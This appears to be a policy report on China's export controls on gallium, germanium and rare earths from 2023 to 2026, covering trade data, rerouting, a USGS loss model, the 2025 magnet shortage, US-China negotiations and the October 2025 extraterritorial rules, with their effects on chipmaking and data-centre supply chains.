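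The larger change came in 2025, when exports to almost every destination fell. Japanese, Korean and European buyers lost supply, although the ban named only the United States. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China's exports of unwrought gallium dropped by 94% from the year before. Exports of germanium metal in the first nine months of each year fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025. South Korean companies told CSIS that they had waited months for gallium licences and that MOFCOM had refused some applications.

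Gallium prices inside and outside China diverged after it announced export controls in July 2023. The Rotterdam price rose 43% within a month, and by early 2024 it was almost double the Chinese price. By May 2025 it had reached $687 a kilogram, more than 150% above its level before the controls. The price in China fell over the same period, partly because solar manufacturers there were moving away from technologies that need gallium. Chinese producers had metal to spare, so the controls, rather than a shortage, almost certainly limited exports.

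The evidence for germanium is less clear. Its European price rose from $3,150 to $5,380 a kilogram between January and October 2025. But prices inside China also rose substantially after 2023, according to *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Some of the increase therefore probably came from stronger demand or tighter supply within China.

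### Why American factories kept running

American imports did not collapse. The figures below come from the U.S. Geological Survey and Tolcin, and those for 2025 are estimates.

| United States, tonnes | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (gross weight) | 424 | 163 | 152 | 110 |
| Reported gallium consumption | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
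| Germanium metal imports | 14 | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (germanium content) | 15 | 14 | 11 | 17 |

Reported American gallium consumption was slightly higher in 2025, under the ban, than in 2024. American companies bought more metal from other countries and made more of their own wafers. The Takshashila Institution concludes from such data that China raised American costs but failed to gain lasting leverage.

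The conclusion is reasonable for the first year, but the consumption figure covers only a small part of the gallium that Americans use. CSIS estimates that they could use as much as 200 tonnes a year, including the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and light-emitting diodes. The jump in metal imports may also overstate what reached factories. Consumers' stocks barely changed in 2025, and Hart and Funaiole point out that companies such as Neo Performance Materials move metal back and forth between their plants in Canada and the United States. Traders building up stocks may also have bought some of the extra metal.

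Wafer imports fell by more than half, with most of the fall in 2023. The loss of Chinese wafers can't explain a drop that large, because China had supplied an average of only 4.8% of these wafers from January 2021 to July 2023. However, a shortage of Chinese gallium may have affected wafer makers in other countries.

Total imports of germanium metal and dioxide fell by a quarter in 2025, from 32 to 24 tonnes. The Takshashila Institution thinks stocks and recycling filled the gap, but there are no recent consumption figures to check this against. An April 2025 survey of American manufacturers recorded "acute" shortages of critical minerals, particularly germanium, according to S&P Global.

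The United States still depends on China for gallium indirectly, through its new suppliers. China's share of American gallium metal imports fell from about 38% in 2022 to below 5% in 2025. Most of the rest came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which produce little or no primary gallium. Their plants recover it from the waste of semiconductor factories, and much of that waste began as Chinese metal. According to CSIS, Japanese refiners get about 60% of their feedstock from China and 40% from domestic scrap. Recycling can't grow much unless new metal enters the system.

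### Rerouting through third countries

Antimony is the easiest of the banned metals to trace because it is traded in much larger quantities. From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025). Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter. Both had just become top-three markets for Chinese antimony, up from outside the top ten in 2023.

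Shipping records show that Thai Unipet Industries, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, sent at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company, Youngsun & Essen, which had previously bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals. The records do not show where the raw material came from, so they cannot prove that these shipments broke the ban. But together with the trade data, they make large-scale rerouting very likely.

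Gallium is harder to trace because a valuable shipment can fit in a few boxes. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, described buying about 200 kilograms a month from China, which would come to 2.4 tonnes a year, or about an eighth of reported American consumption. Agents bought the metal from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country under labels such as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention. American law does not forbid such purchases, so only the Chinese side risks punishment at home.

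Not all the Chinese metal in American import statistics is contraband. Between August 2023 and October 2024, the United States recorded imports of 1.1 tonnes of gallium and 4.5 tonnes of germanium of Chinese origin, although China recorded no direct exports to the United States. Fastmarkets notes that some of this metal may have left China before the controls took effect and spent months in European warehouses.

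To curb evasion, Beijing brought together more than ten central ministries and agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, in May 2025 for a campaign against smuggling. Chinese sellers who fail to check their customers can face fines and export bans, and serious cases can lead to more than five years in prison. MOFCOM has less power abroad. The research firm Rhodium Group reports that a shortage of qualified staff overseas has limited the ministry's checks on end users, though Beijing is trying to fix this.

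This may help explain why gallium exports fell everywhere. If MOFCOM cannot track the metal after it reaches Japan or Germany, it can still stop resale to the United States by approving less gallium for those countries. Exporters who are liable for a customer's resale also have a reason to turn down uncertain orders. This enforcement works, but it harms countries that Beijing did not name in the ban and gives them a reason to pay for new plants.

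### What a full cut-off would cost

USGS estimated the damage shortly before the ban, with a model of what would happen if China stopped all its exports of the metals for a year. The model begins with the market outside China. If r is the new price divided by the old one, and s is the share of gallium supply that buyers outside China lose after using available stocks, then

s = r^0.40 − r^−0.53

The exponents are price elasticities that USGS estimated from past data. A 1% rise in the gallium price increases production by about 0.4% and reduces purchases by about 0.5%. In USGS's central case, a full cut-off raises the price to about 2.6 times its old level. Buyers outside China lose about 86 of every 100 tonnes they normally use. The higher price brings in about 46 tonnes of extra production from other countries, which leaves buyers with roughly 60.

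USGS assumes that American companies lose the same proportion of their gallium supply as everyone else outside China. It then applies the shortage to a table of how much each of 405 American industries buys from the others, and uses an optimisation program to find the production pattern closest to the original that uses no more gallium than is available. Because most chips contain no gallium, USGS also estimates how much of each industry's output needs it and applies the shortage only to that part.

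| Full cut-off for one year | Central estimate of lost US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss is 0.013% of American GDP, but it is more than 300 times the value of the gallium that American companies reported using in 2022. Higher prices account for 6% of the loss, and nearly all the rest comes from products that factories cannot make. Semiconductor manufacturers bear 46.5% of the loss. The rest falls on many industries, including circuit-board assembly, vehicle electronics and computers. Relative to their size, makers of photographic equipment, toys and lamps are among the worst hit.

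The modelled damage is smaller for germanium because other countries produce more of it and hold larger stocks. Those stocks alone could replace up to 58% of China's net exports for a year. The amount available outside China falls by only 5.5%, and the price rises by 26%. The losses are spread fairly evenly across several industries. Chipmakers and makers of measuring instruments lose the most in dollars, while makers of lenses and fibre-optic cable have some of the largest declines relative to their size.

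Chinese gallium exports fell close enough to a full cut-off in 2025 to test some of the USGS predictions. Prices rose far more than USGS expected. Wachtmeister puts the increase in Europe at 365% for gallium, and the average European price of germanium doubled in a year. Yet reported American gallium consumption did not fall, whereas the USGS central case predicted a fall of almost 40%. American buyers may have outbid others, and stocks, scrap and smuggled metal also helped maintain supply.

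The central estimate also assumes that producers outside China would respond quickly. USGS lists unused capacity in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan but is unsure how soon it could start. Primary production outside China was about 9 tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. If stocks run out before new plants open, losses could approach the upper end of the range. CSIS quotes that upper figure, about $8 billion, without mentioning that the central estimate is less than half that.

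A later version of the model, described in USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025), covers 84 minerals and estimates the losses if one country cuts off only the United States. It weights each loss by its probability, which USGS sets at 100% for Chinese restrictions on gallium and germanium. Both metals rank among the ten with the largest expected losses, according to Mining Technology. But USGS assumes that China can stop third countries from sending its metal on to the United States, even after they have processed it. The trade through Thailand and Mexico suggests that this assumption is too pessimistic about American buyers' access.

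For AI hardware, the largest omission in the 2024 estimate is foreign production. USGS counts the metals, compounds and wafers that American factories would lose, but not the lasers, power converters and servers that companies make abroad and sell to the United States. A shortage at a Japanese or Taiwanese supplier could therefore delay an American data centre without being counted in the $3.4 billion. Chinese manufacturers of optical modules, by contrast, could still buy gallium at home. The 2023 controls did not cover their finished modules, so Beijing would need a separate restriction to stop sales of those modules.

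## Rare-earth licensing and the magnet shortage of April to September 2025

China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 reduced supply much faster than its controls on gallium and germanium, which took many months. The rare-earth controls took effect on the day MOFCOM announced them, and within two months carmakers were stopping assembly lines because they could not get magnets. Chip factories kept running, although they depend on several of the same elements.

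### Where chipmaking and data centres use rare earths

AI hardware accounts for a small part of rare-earth demand, but some of the rare earths it uses are hard to replace. The IEA forecast in 2025 that the growth of data centres to 2030 would require rare earths equal to about 3% of 2024 world demand, and gallium equal to 11%, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*.

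The strongest permanent magnets consist of neodymium, iron and boron. They lose strength as they heat up, so manufacturers replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium in magnets that have to work in hot places, such as car motors. Samarium-cobalt magnets withstand more heat but are weaker and cost more. Chipmaking machines use both types in their motors, according to *Rare Earth Elements Explained by a Semiconductor Expert*, on the trade blog DiskMFR. Weaker magnets would make the machines slower or less precise, so toolmakers have no easy substitute. But they don't need much magnet material. ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year, and even if each one contained a tonne of magnets, a year's production would use less than a tenth of what China normally exports in a month.

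Data centres keep much of their data on hard drives, which have neodymium magnets in the motor that spins the disks and in the arm that reads them. A drive typically contains ten to twenty grams of magnet, so a site with 100,000 drives has one or two tonnes. Solid-state drives need no magnets but cost more per terabyte. Cooling fans are easier to adapt, and many already use ferrite magnets, which are mainly iron oxide and contain no rare earths.

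Yttrium protects the machines that etch circuits into wafers. These machines turn a gas containing fluorine or chlorine into a plasma, a cloud of charged particles that eats away exposed material. The plasma also erodes the inside of the machine, and particles that flake off can ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore coat the most exposed parts with yttrium oxide. Saint-Gobain, which sells the coating powder, recommends cheaper aluminium oxide for parts that face less plasma. This saves some yttrium, but the most exposed parts still need it. The United States imported about 470 tonnes of yttrium products in 2024 for all uses, including jet engines, as Jackson, Lampert and colleagues reported for Reuters.

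Chipmakers also polish wafers flat between production steps with a slurry of fine particles. Cerium oxide works well on silicon oxide layers because it softens the surface chemically while scraping it. Silica or alumina slurries can replace it for some of this polishing, and cerium is too cheap and plentiful to give China much leverage over buyers.

A few rare earths end up in chips through sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a solid block, called a target, and the atoms settle on the wafer as a thin film. Scandium causes the most concern. Radio chips for 5G phones and base stations use it, and the world produces only a few tens of tonnes a year. Radio filters without scandium exist but generally handle a narrower band of frequencies. AI accelerators do not need radio filters, but scandium is also used in advanced chip packaging.

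Erbium amplifies light in long-distance optical cables. Its European price rose 50% between early June and 6 August 2026 as traders stocked up in case Beijing tightened its controls, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026).

### The April 2025 licensing rule

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced steep new tariffs on goods from China and most other countries. Two days later China's commerce ministry and customs agency issued Announcement 18, which required export licenses for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. A ministry spokesperson cited national security and non-proliferation, according to CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes the rule as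 a response to the tariffs.

CIRS Group's *China Imposes Export Controls on Certain Medium-to-Heavy Rare-Earth-Related Items* reproduces the text in English. The controls cover the metals, their alloys, oxides and other compounds, and sputtering targets, as well as samarium-cobalt magnets and any neodymium magnet that contains dysprosium or terbium. Switching from one type of heat-resistant magnet to the other would therefore not avoid the need for a licence.

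The April list left out neodymium, cerium and erbium, as well as neodymium magnets made without dysprosium or terbium. It also left out finished motors, fans and hard drives, so a company that could not import magnets could still buy a complete motor from China. The gallium ban of December 2024 had targeted the United States, but the April rule applied to all countries, so Japanese and German buyers needed licences too.

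Under China's regulations on dual-use items, an exporter applying for a license submits the sales contract, a technical description of the goods and documents identifying the final user and purpose. MOFCOM then has 45 working days to decide. Foreign companies complained that officials also asked for production details and customer lists, which many firms regard as trade secrets. Carmakers rarely buy magnets directly, so exporters often had to collect this information through several layers of suppliers.

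CSIS estimated that two months after the rule took effect, MOFCOM had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications. Manufacturers complained that licences arrived sporadically, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets plummet in May* (2025). On 19 June the ministry said only that it had approved "a certain number" of applications.

Customs inspections held up some goods that needed no licence. Exporters had to declare whether each shipment was a controlled item, and customs officers could hold the goods while they questioned the declaration. Controlled and uncontrolled magnets share one customs code, according to the Chinese metals-data firm SMM (2025), and officers cannot tell by looking whether a magnet contains dysprosium. Invezz's *China's rare earth magnet exports tumble amid new restrictions and classification chaos* (2025) reported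 that officers delayed several shipments of lower-performance magnets for electronics and household appliances. Hard-drive magnets, which often need little or no dysprosium, could be delayed in the same way.

### Magnet exports and the factories that stopped

China's magnet exports fell by half from March to April, to about 2,600 tonnes, although the rule did not apply in the first days of the month. In May they halved again. At 1,238 tonnes they were 74% below the level of May 2024 and the lowest for any month since February 2020, according to GDN Online. Chinese customs data show the recovery that followed:

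| 2025 | Magnet exports to all countries, tonnes | To the United States, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| May | 1,238 | 46 |
| June | 3,188 | 353 |
| July | 5,577 | 619 |
| August | 6,146 | 590 |
| September | 5,774 | 421 |

Shipments to the United States fell the most, but in July they were 4.8% higher than a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025). CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* says that American imports never returned to their 2024 levels. The July figure shows that this was not true in every month, but the recovery was uneven, with a fall in September.

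The shortage did not show in the broader trade figures. China's exports of all rare earths rose 23% in May to 5,865 tonnes, the most in a year (Reuters, *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs*, 2025). Most of this tonnage was probably material the rule did not cover, such as cheap cerium and lanthanum. Japan's import totals in 2010 were misleading for the same reason.

Carmakers ran short first. A modern car has dozens of small motors and sensors with magnets in them, in parts such as the power steering, seat belts and speakers, and carmakers cannot finish a car without them. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan. In early June the European association of automotive suppliers said that several plants and production lines had shut. Magnet shipments to Germany had halved between March and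 April, and the head of the German magnet maker Magnosphere warned that car factories could stop by mid-July. Volkswagen's suppliers had obtained a limited number of licences, while Mercedes-Benz planned to stockpile important components.

European semiconductor firms warned in June that they were weeks away from stopping too. No chipmaker or server maker is known to have halted production before exports recovered, probably partly because most of a chip factory's magnets are already inside its machines. A shortage delays new machines and spare parts long before it affects wafer production, whereas a car factory needs new magnets every day. The warning still deserves some weight, because exports recovered at about the time the firms expected to run out. It is therefore unknown how long chip production could have continued if exports had stopped completely.

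### The Geneva and London talks

On 11 May, while the shortage was spreading, American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva agreed to a 90-day tariff truce. China also agreed to take American companies off a trade blacklist, which should have let them buy rare earths again. But Announcement 18 stayed in force and licences remained scarce. Trump accused Beijing of breaking the agreement. CSIS argues that China never formally withdrew from it and used slow licensing to bring Washington back to negotiations.

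China also accused the United States of violating the Geneva agreement. On 13 May the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export controls. On 28 May, according to CSIS, Trump ordered American suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to Chinese customers. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students. On 2 June MOFCOM named all three measures as violations.

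Electronic design automation (EDA) software lets engineers arrange billions of transistors and check a design before a factory makes the chip. Two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the US-based software arm of Germany's Siemens dominate the market. A Chinese designer could keep using programs already installed but would lose updates and technical support, which matter most for the newest manufacturing processes. The order therefore threatened Huawei and other designers of AI chips in China more than it threatened companies making simpler parts.

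Trump and President Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June. The next day Trump said Xi had agreed to let rare earths and magnets flow again, though China did not immediately confirm this, according to Value The Markets' *China says its exports to the US fell 35% in May*. Negotiators then met in London for two days and announced a framework on 11 June. Under it, China would supply rare earths and magnets "up front", and the United States would continue to admit Chinese students. American tariffs on Chinese goods would total 55%, including existing duties, and Chinese tariffs on American goods would be 10%.

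Officials on both sides described an exchange involving export controls. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said after the London meeting that Washington had imposed several measures when rare earths were not arriving, and would lift them in a balanced way as China approved licences. On 27 June MOFCOM said it would approve eligible applications and the United States would cancel a series of restrictions in return. The Commerce Department lifted the software restrictions on 2 July, five weeks after imposing them. Magnet shipments to the United States had already risen more than sevenfold from May to June.

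### The reversal on Nvidia's H20

The dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the 2023 US export limits, began before the magnet shortage. On 9 April, five days after Announcement 18, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments.

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the United States was not trading chips for rare earths. On 14 July Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Lutnick told Reuters the next day, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent now called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London.

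Lutnick also gave a commercial reason: to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been making a similar argument to Trump. In August the administration agreed to issue the licences in exchange for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China.

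### The yttrium shortage continues

The London framework restored magnet supplies much faster than yttrium supplies. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months before the April controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to Nation Thailand's *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (2026). Yttrium exports to other countries fell by about 30%, but they did little to relieve the American shortage because traders feared that China would cut off anyone who resold to the United States.

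By November 2025 yttrium oxide cost $270 a kilogram in Europe, about 45 times its January price, but $7 in China. Six industry sources gave Jackson and colleagues estimates of stocks outside China ranging from one to twelve months' consumption. One trader's stock had fallen from 200 tonnes to five. A source in the chip industry rated the severity of the shortage nine out of ten. Richard Thurston, head of the American chip company Great Lakes Semiconductor, expected longer production times and higher costs but no immediate shutdowns.

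By February 2026, two North American firms that apply the coatings had temporarily halted production, and one of them was turning away small and foreign customers to save yttrium for engine makers. American chipmakers were also waiting for scandium licences, although the shortages had not directly disrupted chip production. Many chipmakers had previously bought scandium through other countries, but MOFCOM now required applicants to name the final user. One US official suspected that Beijing was deliberately targeting the semiconductor industry. The scandium delays are better evidence for this than the yttrium shortage, which also affected engine makers.

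Shipments to the United States remained erratic. China exported about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide there in March 2026, none in May or June, and some in July, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (王, 2026). Some Chinese suppliers hesitated to ship even with a licence, because a customer might pass the material to a restricted user. By November the European price was about $1,150 a kilogram, some 125 times the price in China. An etching machine costs millions of dollars, so its maker can afford yttrium at almost any price but has more trouble finding a seller. The head of the mining company Aclara suspects that the yttrium still traded outside China is mostly stock from before the controls.

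Japan lost even more of its yttrium supply. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi angered Beijing in November 2025 with remarks about defending Taiwan, and in January 2026 China tightened its restrictions on dual-use exports to Japan. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japanese companies bought more from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but Japan's total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes.

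Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, had planned to buy Chinese yttrium, process it in Fukuoka into coating material for chipmaking equipment, and sell some of that material back to China. It opened a sales office in the Chinese city of Shenyang in April 2026, but by August it had almost nothing to spare for export and was considering closing the office. The restrictions also deprived Chinese equipment makers of a potential supplier. AGC, which coats parts for chipmaking machines, kept producing while it looked for material from outside China. TrendForce reported in August that Japan's makers of chipmaking equipment had not yet faced major disruption, and the memory-chip maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected.

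These companies may have been using up their stocks. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Japan could run short of yttrium within months. Japan's industry minister denied it, but the government keeps the size of its reserves secret. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei suggests that Beijing may want to restrict materials while still exporting finished parts, so that foreign manufacturers come to depend on Chinese components (cited in 吳, 2026, *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*). Some Japanese carmakers were reportedly considering using more Chinese motors and magnets.

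China did not treat all countries that make chip equipment alike. As of June 2026, its exports of rare earths and related products to Japan were down 43.8% from a year earlier, while those to the Netherlands were up 121.4%. TrendForce relays speculation that Beijing is protecting its semiconductor-equipment trade with the Netherlands. But goods for much of Europe enter through Rotterdam, so the figures do not show that the material went to ASML or its suppliers.

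A shortage of germanium had reached equipment makers in South Korea by December 2026. Korean makers of laser equipment buy germanium lenses from Japan for carbon dioxide lasers, which cut wafers, drill holes in the boards beneath chips and help generate the light in EUV machines. One Japanese supplier had about a year's stock of germanium at the start of 2026 and almost none by December, according to an industry source cited in South Korea's Electronic Times (권, 2026, *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실*). The wait for the germanium lenses had grown from a year or less to three or four years, and the Korean companies were struggling to build their machines.

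## The October 2025 rules on products made outside China

The April 2025 licensing rule applied to goods leaving China. On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM also claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad and sell to other foreign companies. It published this rule, Announcement 61, with five other sets of export controls, ten days after the United States widened its restrictions on Chinese companies.

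### The Affiliates Rule and Beijing's reasons

Until 29 September 2025, a Chinese company on the US Entity List could keep buying American goods through a subsidiary, as long as the subsidiary was legally separate and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not listed it too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, ended this by automatically extending the owners' restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is also restricted.

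BIS wanted to stop listed companies from setting up new firms to get around the controls. Under the rule, exporters had to find out who owned their customers and could face penalties even for an honest mistake. A temporary licence let some sales continue until 28 November.

Cui Fan, a trade-law professor in Beijing, estimates that the number of restricted Chinese entities rose from just over 1,100 to many thousands. His essay, published in English as *Chinese Top Trade Expert* by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes American firms that suspended sales because they could not tell whether the rule covered their customers. The timing also angered Beijing. Negotiators had met in Madrid in mid-September, and according to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly promised that the United States would add no new technology restrictions.

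MOFCOM gave a different reason for its October rules, saying that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users and that some had illegally obtained Chinese refining technology, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). Three days later MOFCOM complained about the Affiliates Rule and other American measures since Madrid, but described its own rules as a normal improvement to the export-control system.

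A senior American official told the Financial Times that Beijing could not have drafted such a complex system in two weeks and had used the Affiliates Rule as an excuse. Cui agrees that the preparation took much longer. Article 49 of the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024) had authorised MOFCOM to control some goods abroad since December 2024. MOFCOM probably had most of the October package ready and used the American rule as a reason to publish it. The 50% ownership test in Announcement 61 is the part most likely to be a direct response, because Chinese export controls had never contained such a test.

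### Six announcements in one day

The start dates below come from CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, a law firm's summary.

| Announcement | What it controlled | Start date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Synthetic diamond and other superhard materials, including diamond wire saws | 8 November |
| 56 | Equipment for refining rare earths and making magnets, rare-earth ores and chemical extractants | 8 November |
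| 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, and products made from them | 8 November |
| 58 | High-energy lithium batteries, battery materials and the equipment to make them | 8 November |
| 61 | Rare-earth goods that foreign companies trade outside China | 9 October for Chinese-made goods, 1 December for foreign-made goods |
| 62 | Rare-earth technology and related services | 9 October |

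Announcement 57 would have raised the number of controlled rare earths from seven to twelve. Neodymium, praseodymium, lanthanum and cerium, which account for most of the tonnage, were not added. The most important addition for data centres was erbium, because it is used in long-distance optical cables.

Announcement 56 threatened the plants that other countries were building to replace Chinese supply. It covered more than 20 types of equipment and components, and the extractants that separate one rare earth from another. A new refinery in Australia or Texas might have needed Chinese permission to import its mixing tanks and chemicals.

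Announcement 58 covered batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*. Most backup batteries in data centres store much less, so Chinese companies could have kept exporting them freely. But the announcement also covered lithium iron phosphate, the material in many of those batteries, and this would have made them harder to produce outside China.

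On the same day, Beijing put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there. Most were defence companies, but one was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them. It had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, which led to a US investigation of TSMC. The listing also banned Chinese companies and individuals from giving TechInsights data, which could make violations of US chip controls harder to detect.

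### Announcement 61, clause by clause

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) has two lists of goods. The first contains 13 raw materials: the seven rare-earth metals from the April rule, four alloys, dysprosium oxide and terbium oxide. The second contains samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with dysprosium or terbium, any parts, components or modules that contain such magnets, and certain sputtering targets.

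Yttrium oxide, which protects the inside of etching machines, is on neither list. A Japanese company could therefore have coated a part with Chinese yttrium oxide and exported the part without MOFCOM's permission. The Chinese supplier still needed a licence under the April rule to send the oxide to Japan.

Article 1 requires foreign exporters to obtain a MOFCOM licence for three categories of goods:

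- **Foreign-made goods with Chinese content.** These are goods on the second list in which Chinese raw materials from the first list make up at least 0.1% of the value.
- **Foreign-made goods produced with certain technologies.** These can be on either list, and no minimum share applies. The technologies are those for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and for making magnets.
- **Chinese-made goods on either list.** A Japanese trader who bought a Chinese magnet would need a licence to resell it to a buyer in Germany. The law firm behind GvW's *China expands export controls* expected MOFCOM to apply this to stocks that had left China before October.

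Exports to China need no licence under Article 1. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out that it is less clear whether a sale within one foreign country counts as an export.

The second category is also ambiguous. In the English translation, it covers goods that contain Chinese rare earths and are made abroad with the named technologies. But Squire Patton Boggs reads it as covering goods made with Chinese technology, whether or not they contain Chinese metal. On that reading, a Malaysian refinery that used a Chinese process to separate Australian ore would need Beijing's permission to export the dysprosium. Article 49 of the 2024 regulation supports this reading because it refers to technologies that originate in China.

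Under Article 2, MOFCOM will "in principle" refuse applications for sales to foreign military users, to companies on its control list or watch list, and to subsidiaries and branches in which those companies hold 50% or more. Cui counts 82 organisations on the control list, 74 American and eight Taiwanese, although MOFCOM had lifted or suspended its measures against 28 of the American ones. MOFCOM has never published the names on the watch list, so an exporter cannot check whether a customer is on it. Article 3 adds a similar presumption of refusal for goods that could be used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes.

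Article 4 deals directly with chips and AI. MOFCOM would decide case by case on goods for the research, development or production of:

- logic chips at 14 nanometres or below
- memory chips with 256 or more layers
- the production equipment, testing equipment and materials for making those chips.

The same treatment applies to goods for developing AI with potential military uses, which the notice does not define.

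Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes. All leading AI accelerators are made with processes well below 14 nanometres, so Article 4 would apply to controlled goods for any factory that makes these accelerators. The 256-layer limit applies to flash memory, which stores data in solid-state drives, not to high-bandwidth memory.

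Lawyers disagree about how strict and how broad Article 4 is. Mengyun Qiu of the Chinese firm AllBright, writing in Chambers (2026), expects MOFCOM generally to refuse applications for advanced chips and military-related AI. The notice does not support this, because Article 4 lacks the presumption of refusal in Articles 2 and 3. Squire Patton Boggs thinks Article 4 affects every product under Chinese export control, which would include gallium and germanium. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* limits it to the goods in Article 1. That is the more natural reading of a notice about rare earths. The difference may be small in practice, since MOFCOM already reviews the final use of gallium exports.

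Exporters of goods for medical emergencies and disaster relief need no licence, but must notify MOFCOM by email within ten working days of the export.

### The ban on unlicensed technology and services

Announcement 62 restricted exports of the knowledge needed to build a rare-earth industry outside China. It required a licence to export technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths or for making magnets, including designs, process settings and simulation data. The licence requirement also covered know-how for assembling, adjusting, repairing and upgrading production lines.

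China had already banned exports of much of this technology in 2023, but those rules applied only when the technology crossed the border. As Cui explains, Announcement 62 also applied when someone gave the technology to a foreigner inside China. Joint research, consulting, teaching and employment could all count as exports. A Chinese engineer at a German company's laboratory in Shanghai might have needed a licence to explain a separation process to a visiting foreign colleague.

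Two further clauses closed likely loopholes. One required exporters to get a licence for any product, even an ordinary pump, if they knew the buyer would use it in rare-earth production abroad. The other barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to such production without permission. It resembled the American limits on helping advanced chipmaking in China.

The announcement exempted basic research and technology already in the public domain. Newcomers could still have used the published chemistry of solvent extraction, but much of the practical skill in running hundreds of connected tanks is unpublished. Of the six announcements, this one could have done the most to slow the construction of refineries outside China, provided Beijing could stop experienced engineers from taking jobs abroad.

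### A chipmaking tool with Chinese magnets

An example with invented values shows how Announcement 61 would have worked. Suppose a Dutch company builds a chipmaking tool and sells it for $5 million to a factory in Taiwan that makes 5-nanometre chips. The tool contains a $100,000 module that moves the wafer into position. The module's motors contain 20 kilograms of Chinese neodymium magnets, for which the company paid $6,000. The magnets are 4% dysprosium, or 0.8 kilograms, and dysprosium costs $500 a kilogram.

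Neodymium is not on the first list, so only the $400 worth of dysprosium counts towards the threshold:

| Item the company exports | Value | Dysprosium as share of value | Above 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tool | $5,000,000 | 0.008% | No |
| Replacement module | $100,000 | 0.4% | Yes |

The complete tool would probably need no licence, because it would reach the threshold only if it contained at least $5,000 worth of dysprosium, or 10 kilograms at this price. But if the module broke a year later, the company would need a licence to send a replacement. A loose Chinese magnet would need one whatever its value, because it belongs to the third category.

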